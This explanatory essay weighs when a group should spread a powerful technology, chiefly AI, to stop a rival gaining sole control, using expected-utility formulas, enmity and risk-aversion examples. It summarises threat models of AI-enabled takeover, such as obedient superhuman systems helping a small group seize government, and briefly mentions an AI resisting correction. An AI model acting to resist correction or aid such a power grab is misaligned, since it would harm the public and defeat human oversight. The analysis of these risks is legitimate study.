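# Spreading a powerful technology to guard against a rival's sole control

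## The argument for spreading a technology that a rival might control

A group that develops a dangerous technology may do better to share it widely than to keep it secret if people with very different values could otherwise become its only holders. The group accepts less influence for itself, and some added danger for everybody, to rule out the result it fears most. The best-known use of this argument is the founding of the AI organisation OpenAI in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a statement that OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same reasoning applies to any technology that could give its holder lasting power over everyone else.

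Suppose two groups share a country. The Pluralists want people to live as they choose. The Unifiers want everyone to follow one common way of life and regard variety as an evil in itself. Engineers in both groups are working on a machine that can read any message and disable any weapon. Whoever owns the only one can stop others from building a second.

The Pluralists work out the design and suspect that the Unifiers are a few months behind or perhaps slightly ahead. They could keep it secret and try to build the machine first. They would then shape the country as they like if they succeeded, but live under the Unifiers' rules, probably for good, if they failed. Or they could publish the design. The Unifiers would then get the machine, but so would dozens of towns, companies and clubs, and none of them could silence the rest. The Pluralists would lose their chance of running the country alone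 and have no control over how carefully others handle the machine.

### The five premises

The case for publishing rests on five premises:

1. A rival may gain sole control of the technology.
2. By the group's own values, that would be very bad.
3. The group cannot count on getting there first.
4. Wide distribution prevents anyone from gaining sole control.
5. The danger that distribution adds is smaller than the loss it avoids.

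The argument needs all five premises. For example, a group that is sure to win has no reason to share, and a group that publishes but still ends up under its rival's control has accepted the drawbacks of publishing without any benefit.

Two papers describe how advanced AI could let a single party take control of everything. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a period in which AI speeds up technological progress enormously. A country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could act as a de facto world government. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let them rule with far fewer supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, adds that the AI need not malfunction for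 this to happen. A tiny group that secretly trained obedient, broadly superhuman systems could tell them to help it take over the US government, and later the world.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted these forecasts in *Should AI Be Open?*, his 2015 response to OpenAI's launch. He expected a government to act against any company that grew even a quarter as powerful as itself. He thought a company could avoid this only if AI abilities jumped very suddenly, and in that case he saw no sense in giving the research to everyone, including villains. This is a fair reply about companies, but it is much less reassuring to someone who fears that a government will control the technology.

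How bad the rival's rule would be depends partly on how long it would last. Human supporters waver, retire and die, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily, and so keep its values in force for an extremely long time. Alexander was also unmoved by this sort of worry. Rule by one of Google's founders was not his first choice, but he did not think it comparable to the destruction of the human race. Much of the dispute depends on that comparison, because someone who thinks the rival's rule would be merely disappointing will accept very little extra danger to prevent it.

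A simple model gives a starting point for estimating the chances of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams racing to build the first AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. They say the model also fits other races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. When nobody knows how capable any team is, all the teams choose the same level of safety and have an equal chance of winning, which is a half with two teams and a fifth with five. A conscientious group may do worse, because testing takes time. Alexander illustrates this with Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother and so wins any fair race.

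The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that when publication gives developers the same algorithms, they can differ only in things like computing power and data. More of them will therefore be close to the front, and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Publication might not prevent a monopoly, so the fourth premise describes the best case. Bostrom leaves open whether making a monopoly less likely is desirable, since that depends on a person's values and on whose preferences would prevail if a small group did capture the future.

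Spreading a technology may give some protection even to people who never get a copy. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes how the native nations of North America played Spain, France, Britain and other empires against one another. The empires broke their treaties, but according to the essay, the balance between them protected the nations for two centuries. The essay concludes that a community should "prefer two Leviathans to one", where a Leviathan is an all-powerful ruler. It adds that this strategy stops working once people believe that one of the empires has captured the nation.

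*Should AI Be Open?* uses a parable to show the danger that distribution adds. In the 1920s, some wealthy and learned people foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first nation to have it will rule the world. Uranium is scarce enough for one nation to corner the supply, so they pay physicists to find a bomb that doesn't need it. The physicists find one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but it blows up the hemisphere unless the builder gets it exactly right. The planners post instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. They were right that a monopoly was possible and that publication would prevent it, but they never compared the danger of a monopoly with the danger of letting everyone build the bomb.

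Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, describes the same tension without a parable in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Some risks from AI are reasons to restrict access, while the risk that a few people gather all the power is a reason to widen it, and a measure against one can make the other worse. He expects neither extreme to turn out well. The Pluralists therefore have to decide how much danger is worth accepting, given their chance of winning and the share they would keep. A short formula can express this tradeoff.

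### What counts as a hedge

A hedge is an action that gives up some value in good outcomes to avoid a larger loss in bad ones. For example, a homeowner who buys fire insurance is poorer by the premium in every year without a fire.

Sole control means that one group holds the technology and can stop everyone else from using it or resisting it. A company that is the only seller for a year does not have sole control if it cannot keep competitors out. Sole control also differs from world government. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A federation in which everyone has a voice would be a singleton, and a person can consistently want such a federation while fearing that a small group will take control of the future.

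Distribution means making the technology itself, not just its benefits, available to many independent parties. Ten subsidiaries that take orders from one head office count as one party because they are not independent.

Hedging is different from trying to win, although the two are easy to confuse. Barak worries about concentrated power, but he also wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep their "qualitative edge" over China, because he thinks a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free. He responds by seeking more computing power, energy and talent for his own side. A hedger can fully share his fear but responds by giving up part of the lead.

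Deterrence relies on a threat, which works only if the rival believes it and minds the consequences. A hedge instead changes what the rival can do. After the Pluralists publish, the Unifiers may be just as determined to rule the country, but other people now have machines too. Publishing can also deter the Unifiers if the new owners are willing to strike back.

Finally, many people share technology for reasons that have nothing to do with a rival. Bostrom lists several: researchers publish to build their reputations, firms give software away so they can sell technical support, and some laboratories want to do good. One way to tell these motives from hedging is to imagine that the rival disappears, because a generous inventor would still publish while a pure hedger would keep the technology.

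Sharing a technology as a hedge also works only if the sharing continues until the technology becomes decisive. An inventor who shares out of generosity and later stops has still done some good, but a hedger who stops just before that point has gained no protection. Bostrom observes that a laboratory could be open at first and stop sharing when the critical moment comes, and that openness it can reverse is not a credible commitment to share.

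In practice, people have mixed motives for spreading a technology. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that a coalition of 25 technology companies and other bodies, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a statement in favour of open weights in July 2026. An AI model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints the statement. The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". This resembles the hedging argument, although they mean commercial gains, not rule over other people. They also promise lower costs for customers and continued American leadership, which is a plan for winning. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

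### What can be spread

Calls to share a technology can mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things people may mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, distributing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in decisions about it. The hedging argument is easier to follow if proposals for sharing are grouped by what the recipient ends up holding.

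| What is spread | What recipients can do | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Build the technology, if they have the skill and materials | Nobody, after publication |
| A working copy | Run the technology and alter it | Nobody, after release |
| Supervised access | Use the technology on the holder's terms | The holder |
| A vote over one shared system | Help to decide what the system does | Whoever could seize the system |
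| The proceeds | Spend the money or enjoy the products | Whoever collects the earnings |

People can share a working copy of a technology without sharing the knowledge needed to improve it. Alexander returned to the subject in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), now neutral about open weights. He explains that his earlier objection assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anybody who had them could run a leading laboratory. People who download a model's weights today can use the model, he writes, but cannot improve it. If he is right, a working copy gives its owner less power than full knowledge would, and gives a careless owner less scope to advance the technology.

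Secrecy about a technique or a model's weights can fail quickly. Seger and colleagues describe how Google Research published a technique for imitating styles in computer-generated art but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced the technique within 11 days and released it. Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academics and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within a week. A group that chooses secrecy may therefore only delay distribution.

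Supervised access lets others use a technology while its owner keeps control of it. For example, a company may let customers send requests to a model that runs on the company's computers. Governments could do something similar jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that could give countries a legitimate way to use advanced AI. A vote goes further, because the members decide together what a single system does. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing AI systems to take in the beliefs and values of several users, so that competing developers have less reason to race.

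People can share the benefits of a technology without sharing the technology itself. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to design chemical weapons. A few approved researchers could run the tool while everyone who needs the medicines receives them. Seger and colleagues also describe the Windfall Clause, a proposal that firms bind themselves to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever reached about 1% of the world's economic output.

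The hedging argument applies most directly to spreading knowledge and working copies. Customers with supervised access, and citizens who receive a share of the profits, still depend on whoever holds the technology. If the Unifiers owned the only machine, they could send every Pluralist a monthly cheque and still rule the country. A vote over a shared system could prevent sole control, but only while no member can seize the system and ignore the others. Published knowledge needs no such guarantee because the publisher cannot take it back, but this also makes publishing it dangerous.

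### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Rivals may disagree because they believe different things or because they want different things. *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023), a paper in economic theory, models disagreement about facts. Its players hold different views of how productive a technology is, and they learn more about its productivity as they put in more effort. When there is only one technology, the optimist works harder early on. Disagreement can even be useful here if the parties have a reason to persuade each other, but they lose that reason when each is better off if the others fail.

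The Pluralists and the Unifiers could agree on every fact about the machine, and on what life would be like under either group, and still want opposite things. For the hedging argument, a disagreement is deep when more evidence would not remove it. An example in *Should AI Be Open?* illustrates this, although Alexander uses it to explain why an AI might resist correction. Aliens arrive and say that they created humanity and meant people to eat their children. They offer to correct their mistake. People who believed them would still fight them off, because learning what their makers intended would not change what they want for their children.

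Most real quarrels contain both kinds of disagreement. Some Unifiers may favour a common way of life only because they expect it to reduce crime, and they might change their minds if crime went up. Such a rival is less frightening because it shares a goal with the Pluralists and has a reason to correct its mistakes. But this is reassuring only if the rival stays open to evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a religious believer could use advances in neuroscience to make his own beliefs much harder to change. A disagreement that evidence could once have settled would then be as permanent as a deep one.

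Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how bad a rival's success is by one's own values. A deep disagreement does not always involve high enmity. Two parties may never agree on which music the state should pay for, but the losers will come to accept the result. At an enmity of 0, a group does not care who succeeds. At 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. Above 1, it would prefer the disaster, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not model. They also think that rivals can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

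In their model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, but enmity between real rivals can be unequal. The Pluralists may dread living under the Unifiers, while the Unifiers would find living among the Pluralists irritating but bearable. The Pluralists then have a much stronger reason to publish than the Unifiers, even if both groups agree about how dangerous the machine is and who is likely to build it first.

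## When a sure share beats a gamble on sole control

The Pluralists can compare publishing with secrecy by calculating the expected utility of each, which is how decision theorists usually compare options. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that an option's expected utility is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

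Armstrong and colleagues value a disaster at 0, a team's own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If the Pluralists' enmity towards the Unifiers is 0.9, they value Unifier rule at 0.1, barely better than a disaster, but with an enmity of 0.2 they value it at 0.8.

People can easily pick a number for enmity without noticing what gamble it commits them to. Stefánsson describes a way to measure utilities, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which a person chooses between a middling outcome for sure and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. Here, the Pluralists choose between certain Unifier rule and a gamble that ends in either their own sole control or disaster. Their enmity is the highest chance of disaster at which they would still take the gamble. An enmity of 0.9 therefore means accepting a 90% chance of disaster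 for a 10% chance of running the country. Many people who call a rival's rule "almost as bad as a disaster" would refuse that gamble, so their enmity is lower than they think.

Expected utility theory assumes that people will risk even a terrible outcome for a small gain if the chance of that outcome is low enough, so it rules out the objection that no chance of disaster is ever acceptable. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for £10, but Stefánsson points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, although a car might kill them.

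### The value of each choice

Suppose the Pluralists keep the design secret and no disaster happens. They win with probability p and get 1. Otherwise the Unifiers win and the Pluralists get 1 − e. The average is p + (1 − p)(1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)e. A disaster happens with probability d0 and is worth 0, so the average has to shrink by that proportion:

**Value of holding back = (1 − d0) × [1 − (1 − p)e]**

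*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses an equivalent formula for firms with equal chances of winning a race to build a very powerful AI. The formula assumes that a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. If the Unifiers are more careless than the Pluralists, the formula understates the value of holding back for a given total risk, because more of the disasters happen in races the Pluralists would have lost anyway.

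If the Pluralists publish, they keep a share x of the influence over how the country turns out. With linear values, half of the influence is exactly half as good as all of it. The Pluralists therefore get x from their own share and (1 − x)(1 − e) from everyone else's, which adds up to 1 − (1 − x)e. The risk of disaster is now d:

**Value of distributing = (1 − d) × [1 − (1 − x)e]**

This treats everyone outside the Pluralist camp as a Unifier, which is too pessimistic. Suppose the Pluralists and the Unifiers each end up with 30% of the influence, and the other 40% goes to towns and clubs that the Pluralists dislike only mildly, with an enmity of 0.2. If the Pluralists' enmity towards the Unifiers is 0.9, the result is worth 1 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.65 to them. They would get the same value from holding 61% of the influence and leaving the rest to the Unifiers. When estimating x, they should therefore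 count part of the influence that goes to people they can live with.

### The highest disaster risk worth accepting

Distribution is better as long as its value is higher than the value of holding back. Setting the two values equal and solving for d gives the break-even disaster risk:

**Highest acceptable d = 1 − (1 − d0) × [1 − (1 − p)e] ÷ [1 − (1 − x)e]**

For example, suppose that the Pluralists have a 30% chance of winning, that secrecy carries no risk of disaster, and that they would keep half of the influence if they published. Their share could be larger than their chance of winning because they have many supporters but are slow, careful engineers.

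With an enmity of 0.9, holding back is worth 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Publishing is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 if it causes no disaster. The Pluralists should publish if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, because a risk that high lowers the expected value of publishing to roughly 0.37, the same as holding back.

With an enmity of 0.2, holding back is worth 0.86 and publishing 0.90, so the limit falls to about 4%. The Pluralists would still do slightly better with a sure half than with a 30% chance of everything, but losing to the Unifiers is no longer bad enough to justify much danger.

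The limit applies to the total risk of disaster, including any risk already present under secrecy. If that risk is 10% and enmity is 0.9, secrecy is worth only 0.333 and the limit rises to about 39%. Publishing can then add about 29 percentage points of risk before it becomes the worse choice.

### Why deep disagreement is not enough

If the Pluralists would keep only 30% of the influence after publishing, the same as their chance of winning, the two expressions in square brackets become identical. Before accounting for disaster risk, holding back and publishing are both worth 0.37 if enmity is 0.9, and 0.86 if it is 0.2. Publishing therefore gains the Pluralists nothing at any level of enmity, and any disaster risk it adds makes it the worse choice.

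With linear values, greater enmity toward the Unifiers doesn't strengthen the case for publishing, even though the purpose of the hedge was to avoid a dreadful outcome. Publishing exchanges a 70% chance of complete Unifier rule for a guaranteed 70% share of influence for them. The average loss is the same, so greater enmity makes both outcomes worse by the same amount.

When both choices carry the same disaster risk, the advantage of publishing over holding back is (1 − d0) × e × (x − p). Enmity (e) only multiplies the difference between the share (x) and the chance of winning (p). If the two are equal, publishing has no advantage, and if the share is smaller, more enmity makes publishing worse relative to holding back. At an enmity of 0.9, a Pluralist who would keep just 20% gets 0.28 from publishing and 0.37 from holding back.

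A group with linear values therefore needs a reason to publish besides fear of the rival. One possible reason is that it would keep a share larger than its chance of winning. This might be true of a small laboratory with many allies, which would probably lose a race but could still have a lot of influence in a country where everyone has the machine.

Trade can also make a share more valuable than its size suggests. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win and would have equal influence after publication. The laws in cities make up 80% of what matters to one rival, and the laws in the countryside make up 80% of what matters to the other. If each has half the say over both places, each gets half of what it wants. If they trade so that each decides everything in the place it cares about more, each gets 80%. With an enmity of 1 and no disaster risk from secrecy, the trade raises the acceptable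 disaster risk from zero to just under 38%. The Unifiers would be poor partners for such a deal, because they regard variety anywhere in the country as an evil.

Sharing can also make a disaster less likely. Bova and colleagues study how the Windfall Clause would affect an AI race. A firm that has pledged to donate part of its winnings has less to gain from winning, and so less reason to cut corners on safety. In their main example, two firms have an enmity of 0.5 towards each other. Both expect to benefit from pledging all their winnings as long as they consider the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster.

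Dividing the prize produces this benefit only because it removes the temptation to cut corners. If there were no disaster, each firm could expect 0.75 with or without a pledge to split the prize equally. But under the model's formulas, the race carries an average disaster risk of about 23%, which reduces 0.75 to about 0.58. A full pledge removes the temptation that creates this risk, so each firm can expect the whole 0.75. This result is about sharing the proceeds of a technology. Publishing a dangerous design could make a disaster more likely, and the firms' example gives no reason to expect otherwise.

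### Diminishing returns

The remaining reason to prefer a sure share is that the first part of a group's influence may be worth more to it than the last. Daniel Bernoulli gave an example that closely resembles the choice between a gamble and a share in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad. He must bring the goods home by sea, and one ship in ten sinks. On average, 7,200 ducats' worth will arrive whether he uses one ship or several. But Bernoulli calculates that the shipment is worth 6,751 ducats to him in one ship and 7,033 if he divides it equally between two.

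Dividing the cargo helps because losing everything would hurt Sempronius more than twice as much as losing half. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain matters less to a person the more he already has. He also considered a poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The poor man may be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, even though it pays 10,000 on average. A rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

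Bernoulli also printed a 1728 letter in which another mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, suggested that satisfaction from wealth grows with its square root. Forty million ducats would then give twice the satisfaction of ten million, instead of four times as much. The same curve can describe influence. With square-root returns, a 30% share gives the Pluralists about 55% of the benefit of having everything, since the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55.

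This changes the formula for distributing by replacing x with its square root. With an enmity of 1, a 30% chance of winning and no disaster risk from secrecy, holding back is worth 0.30, while a sure 30% share is worth about 0.55. The Pluralists should therefore publish if the risk of disaster from publishing is below about 45%. With linear values, they would have accepted no risk.

The table gives the highest acceptable disaster risk when the chance of winning is 30% and secrecy carries no risk of disaster.

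| Enmity | Linear values, 30% share | Linear values, 50% share | Square-root returns, 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 33% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 45% |

We can also measure the effect by the smallest sure share the Pluralists would accept instead of the gamble. Economists call the amount a person would give up to avoid a gamble the risk premium, and Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) relates it to a measure of risk aversion. With square-root returns, a 30% chance of everything is worth the same as a sure 9%, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The gamble yields 30% on average, so the Pluralists would give up 21 percentage points of influence to avoid it. If publishing adds no disaster risk, both figures are the same at every level of enmity above zero. If it does add risk, enmity affects how much of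 it they should accept for the sake of the hedge.

How much a group should give up for a sure share also depends on what it has elsewhere. Bernoulli describes a merchant, Caius, who has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea and a 5% chance of losing them. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should buy it only if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles. Similarly, Pluralists who already have a secure homeland abroad need a hedge less than those who would have nowhere left to live as they choose.

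The choice depends heavily on the shape of the utility curve, which need not be a square root. Bernoulli's curve is logarithmic, so utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. He concluded that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might win. A group that valued influence on the same curve would accept any share, however small, over a gamble that could leave it with none.

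Returns to control can also increase. If Pluralists with a 30% share are outvoted on everything, they might get only 9% of the benefit of sole control, and they would do better to gamble. The Unifiers may be in this position too, since a country where 70% of people follow the common way of life still has the variety they object to.

The kind of curve that fits a group depends on what the group wants. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers a future in which AI opens up astronomical resources in space. A tiny share of these could satisfy someone who wants a good life for their family, but not someone who wants to fill as much of space as possible with happy people.

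### Being cautious about risk itself

Expected utility theory uses diminishing returns to explain all aversion to risk. Stefánsson writes that the theory requires people to be neutral about risks to utility but lets them avoid risks to money or other goods. If an extra unit of influence is always worth the same to the Pluralists, the theory gives them no reason to prefer a sure 30% share of influence to a 30% chance of having all of it.

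Some philosophers think expected utility theory leaves out a reasonable kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be certain of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by diminishing returns, although only the first drinker has them.

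The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, can distinguish them. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. A cautious person gives each improvement a weight smaller than the probability of getting it. They might, for example, use the square of the probability, so that a 30% chance counts as 9%.

This changes the result for linear values. At an enmity of 0.9, holding back gives the Pluralists at least 0.1, with a 30% chance of another 0.9. Someone who squares the probability values this at 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.18. A sure 30% share is still worth 0.37, so publishing now has an advantage even though the share equals the chance of winning.

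The same caution makes disaster count for more. If publishing carries a disaster risk d, the person multiplies 0.37 by the square of 1 − d. The break-even risk is about 30%, compared with zero under ordinary expected utility. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would choose secrecy at this level of enmity, because secrecy carries no risk of disaster in this example and Unifier rule is slightly better than a disaster.

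Whether this kind of caution is rational is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed objection is that people who follow such rules may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through. This is a practical problem for a hedge that works only if a group keeps sharing until the technology becomes decisive.

Everyday caution is also poor evidence about how anyone values influence over the future. Stefánsson explains a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, no matter how rich they were. If diminishing returns to money were the reason, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people must usually have some other reason for refusing small gambles. The Pluralists should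 not infer that they have steeply diminishing returns to influence just because they dislike betting.

### When the rival's control seems worse than disaster

The values can still be calculated when enmity is above 1. Suppose the Pluralists set their enmity at 1.5, which makes Unifier rule worth −0.5 to them. With a 30% chance of winning and no disaster risk, keeping the design secret is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05. A certain disaster is worth 0, so the Pluralists would do better to destroy the country than to keep the secret.

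If they would keep half of the influence, publishing is worth 0.25 without a disaster, and it therefore beats holding back at any disaster risk, including 100%. This is true whenever enmity exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. With a 30% chance, that threshold is about 1.43. At an enmity of 1.2, publishing is better only if the disaster risk is below 60%.

If the Pluralists would keep only a 30% share, publishing without a disaster is also worth −0.05, and every increase in the risk of disaster makes publishing more attractive. They would then have a reason to remove the safety instructions before publishing the design. This is sabotage, even if it involves the same act as a hedge, because its benefit comes from the disaster.

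This conclusion follows from setting enmity at 1.5, so it does not refute the whole argument. Someone with that enmity would choose certain disaster over any gamble that gives them less than a one-in-three chance of winning and otherwise leaves their rival in charge. If they recoil from that choice, they should lower their estimate of enmity, and the formula will have helped them find an exaggeration.

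A person might also stand by the estimate, and whether this is reasonable depends on what counts as a disaster. Bova and colleagues note that the race model can cover disasters from which society eventually recovers, and that one possible result is a complete ban on the technology. Someone could reasonably prefer a long recession and a ban to permanent rule by the Unifiers. But if the disaster kills everyone, an enmity above 1 means that living under the Unifiers would be worse than nobody living at all, which is a much stronger claim and needs a much stronger defence.

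Even a well-considered estimate applies only to the person who makes it. The Pluralists might accept up to a 33% risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.9, while a neighbour with the same prospects but an enmity of 0.2 would accept only 4%. If the Pluralists publish at a risk of 20%, they expose the neighbour to five times the risk she would accept. The formula can show what is best by the Pluralists' own values, but it does not give them the right to take the risk on her behalf.

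### Which estimates matter most

The earlier example had an enmity of 0.9, a 30% chance of winning, a 50% share and no disaster risk from secrecy. Its limit was 33%. The table shows how the limit changes when one estimate moves by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

| Estimate | Limit if it is 0.1 lower | Limit if it is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 49% | 16% |
| Share after distribution (x) | 20% | 42% |
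| Enmity (e) | 27% | 40% |

The chance of winning has the largest effect, followed by the share. A group that overestimates its chance of winning by 10 percentage points could turn down a hedge it should accept. Small errors in estimating enmity matter less, although the difference between 0.9 and 0.2 matters a great deal.

Errors in estimating the chance of winning and the share can partly cancel out. More computing power, for example, would help a group both to win a race and to keep more influence after publication. If both estimates in the example were 10 points too low, the true limit would be 28%, not far from 33%. The difference between the two estimates therefore deserves more attention than either one alone.

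When a group's share is close to its chance of winning, the choice depends on the shape of its returns. At an enmity of 0.9, a group with a 30% chance of winning and a 30% share should accept no disaster risk for the sure share if its returns are linear, but up to 38% if they follow a square root. Two members of the same group could therefore agree on every probability and fear the rival equally, yet disagree about whether to publish because one of them would be content with a third of the country.

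None of these calculations estimates the disaster risk that publication would bring. The Pluralists need separate evidence about how many people would build the machine and how carefully they would use it. If that evidence leaves them unsure whether the risk is 10% or 50%, they cannot use a limit of 33% to decide whether to publish.

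## How bad the rival's control would be

In the running example, the Pluralists would accept a disaster risk of up to 33% if their enmity towards the Unifiers is 0.9, but only 4% if it is 0.2. Enmity measures how the country would turn out under the Unifiers' permanent control, so the Pluralists cannot estimate it from their dislike of how the Unifiers behave today. The outcome depends on what the Unifiers want, how much land and wealth that would take, whether it would leave room for the Pluralists' way of life, and whether the Unifiers would change their minds after longer thought. It also depends on which Unifier ends up in charge.

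### Rivals who want only so much

Bostrom and colleagues call values "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. Linear values can't be satisfied this way, because each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last.

Suppose the machine makes its owner rich enough to settle a hundred empty islands, each big enough for a whole society. The Homesteaders want one island where they can follow their own customs. The Shrine-builders want as many shrines as possible, and the hundredth island of shrines matters to them as much as the first. The Unifiers would be comfortable on one island, but they object to variety on the other 99. The table shows how each group's victory would affect a Pluralist who needs only one island.

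| Winner | Islands it needs | What it loses by leaving the Pluralists one island | The Pluralist's enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesteaders | 1 | Almost nothing | Close to 0 |
| Shrine-builders | 100 | A hundredth of everything they want | Close to 1, unless they care a little about others |
| Unifiers | 1 | Their goal of a single way of life | Close to 1 |

The Homesteaders have enough to share, but they might still keep everyone off the spare islands for fear that somebody there would build a second machine. The Unifiers need little for themselves, but they are still impossible to live beside. Bostrom and colleagues therefore limit their argument to values that nobody directly opposes and that compete with more popular values only for resources.

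A winner with linear values may also leave something for other people if it cares about them even slightly. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a lot about giving people the meat they want and a little about animals. She allows factory farming while the country is poor, because it makes meat cheaper, but discourages it once the country is rich enough. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however rich the country became. With great wealth, then, whether the winner cares at all can matter more than how much it cares. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay every human being $40,000 a year.

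This reassures only people who want little. If the Shrine-builders give up one island in a hundred, a Pluralist who needs only one island has an enmity close to 0, but a Pluralist who wants as many free societies as possible has an enmity of 0.99.

People's wants can also grow as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good, argues that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy. A Homesteader leader with a slight taste for monuments might need only one island for farmland and cover the other 99 with statues of himself. Some people also want to have more than a rival does, and two rivals can't both get that, however rich they are.

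Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the income they could draw from their combined $16 trillion, assuming a 5% return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, since future fortunes could be far larger.

The argument from abundance also depends on the technology creating abundance. A machine that reads messages and disables weapons gives its owner control but doesn't produce food. A ruler who cared slightly about the Pluralists might then treat them as the planner in the poor country treats animals, because being kind to them would still mean giving up something he wanted more.

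*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about one person controlling artificial superintelligence (ASI), attributes much historical cruelty to motives of this kind. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for the rubber trade, and some of the worst treatment of Russian serfs came from nobles facing financial ruin. The Russian example is weak evidence, because the essay's author learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models. But if the explanation is right, the Pluralists have more to fear from a ruler indifferent to them who is poor than from one who is rich.

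### How small differences become large

Two groups can agree about almost everything while resources are scarce and still want very different futures. Suppose the Pluralists have friendly neighbours, the Scholars. Both groups put good health first, but after that the Pluralists want lively, varied towns and the Scholars want libraries.

If good health for everyone costs 10 units of wealth and the country has 10, the two groups would spend the money identically. If the country has 1,000, the Scholars would spend the other 990 on libraries. A Pluralist who has linear values and no use for libraries would count that as 10 units out of a possible 1,000, which is an enmity of 0.99. Enmity rises with wealth here, even though neither group's values change, because the groups agree only on how to spend the first 10 units.

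Philosophers and AI researchers call the general version of this worry the fragility of value. The idea is that if a powerful agent steers the world extremely hard towards slightly wrong values, the result will be almost worthless by the right ones. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith discusses this as a reason to fear advanced AI, and accepts it for agents that pursue long-term outcomes, unless they also give real weight to exactly the right values.

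The same reasoning applies to people. Carlsmith observes that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility also predict trouble from slight psychological differences between two humans, or between one person's younger and older selves. Anyone who finds this plausible should worry about other people as well as AI. Defenders of the theory who find it implausible need to explain why AI is different, and they can answer that AIs differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

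Forethought gives an example from moral philosophy. Some people think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, and others think it consists of getting what one wants. Today both groups would recommend good health. But somebody with advanced technology who cared only about pleasure might design a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second group would consider a poor life.

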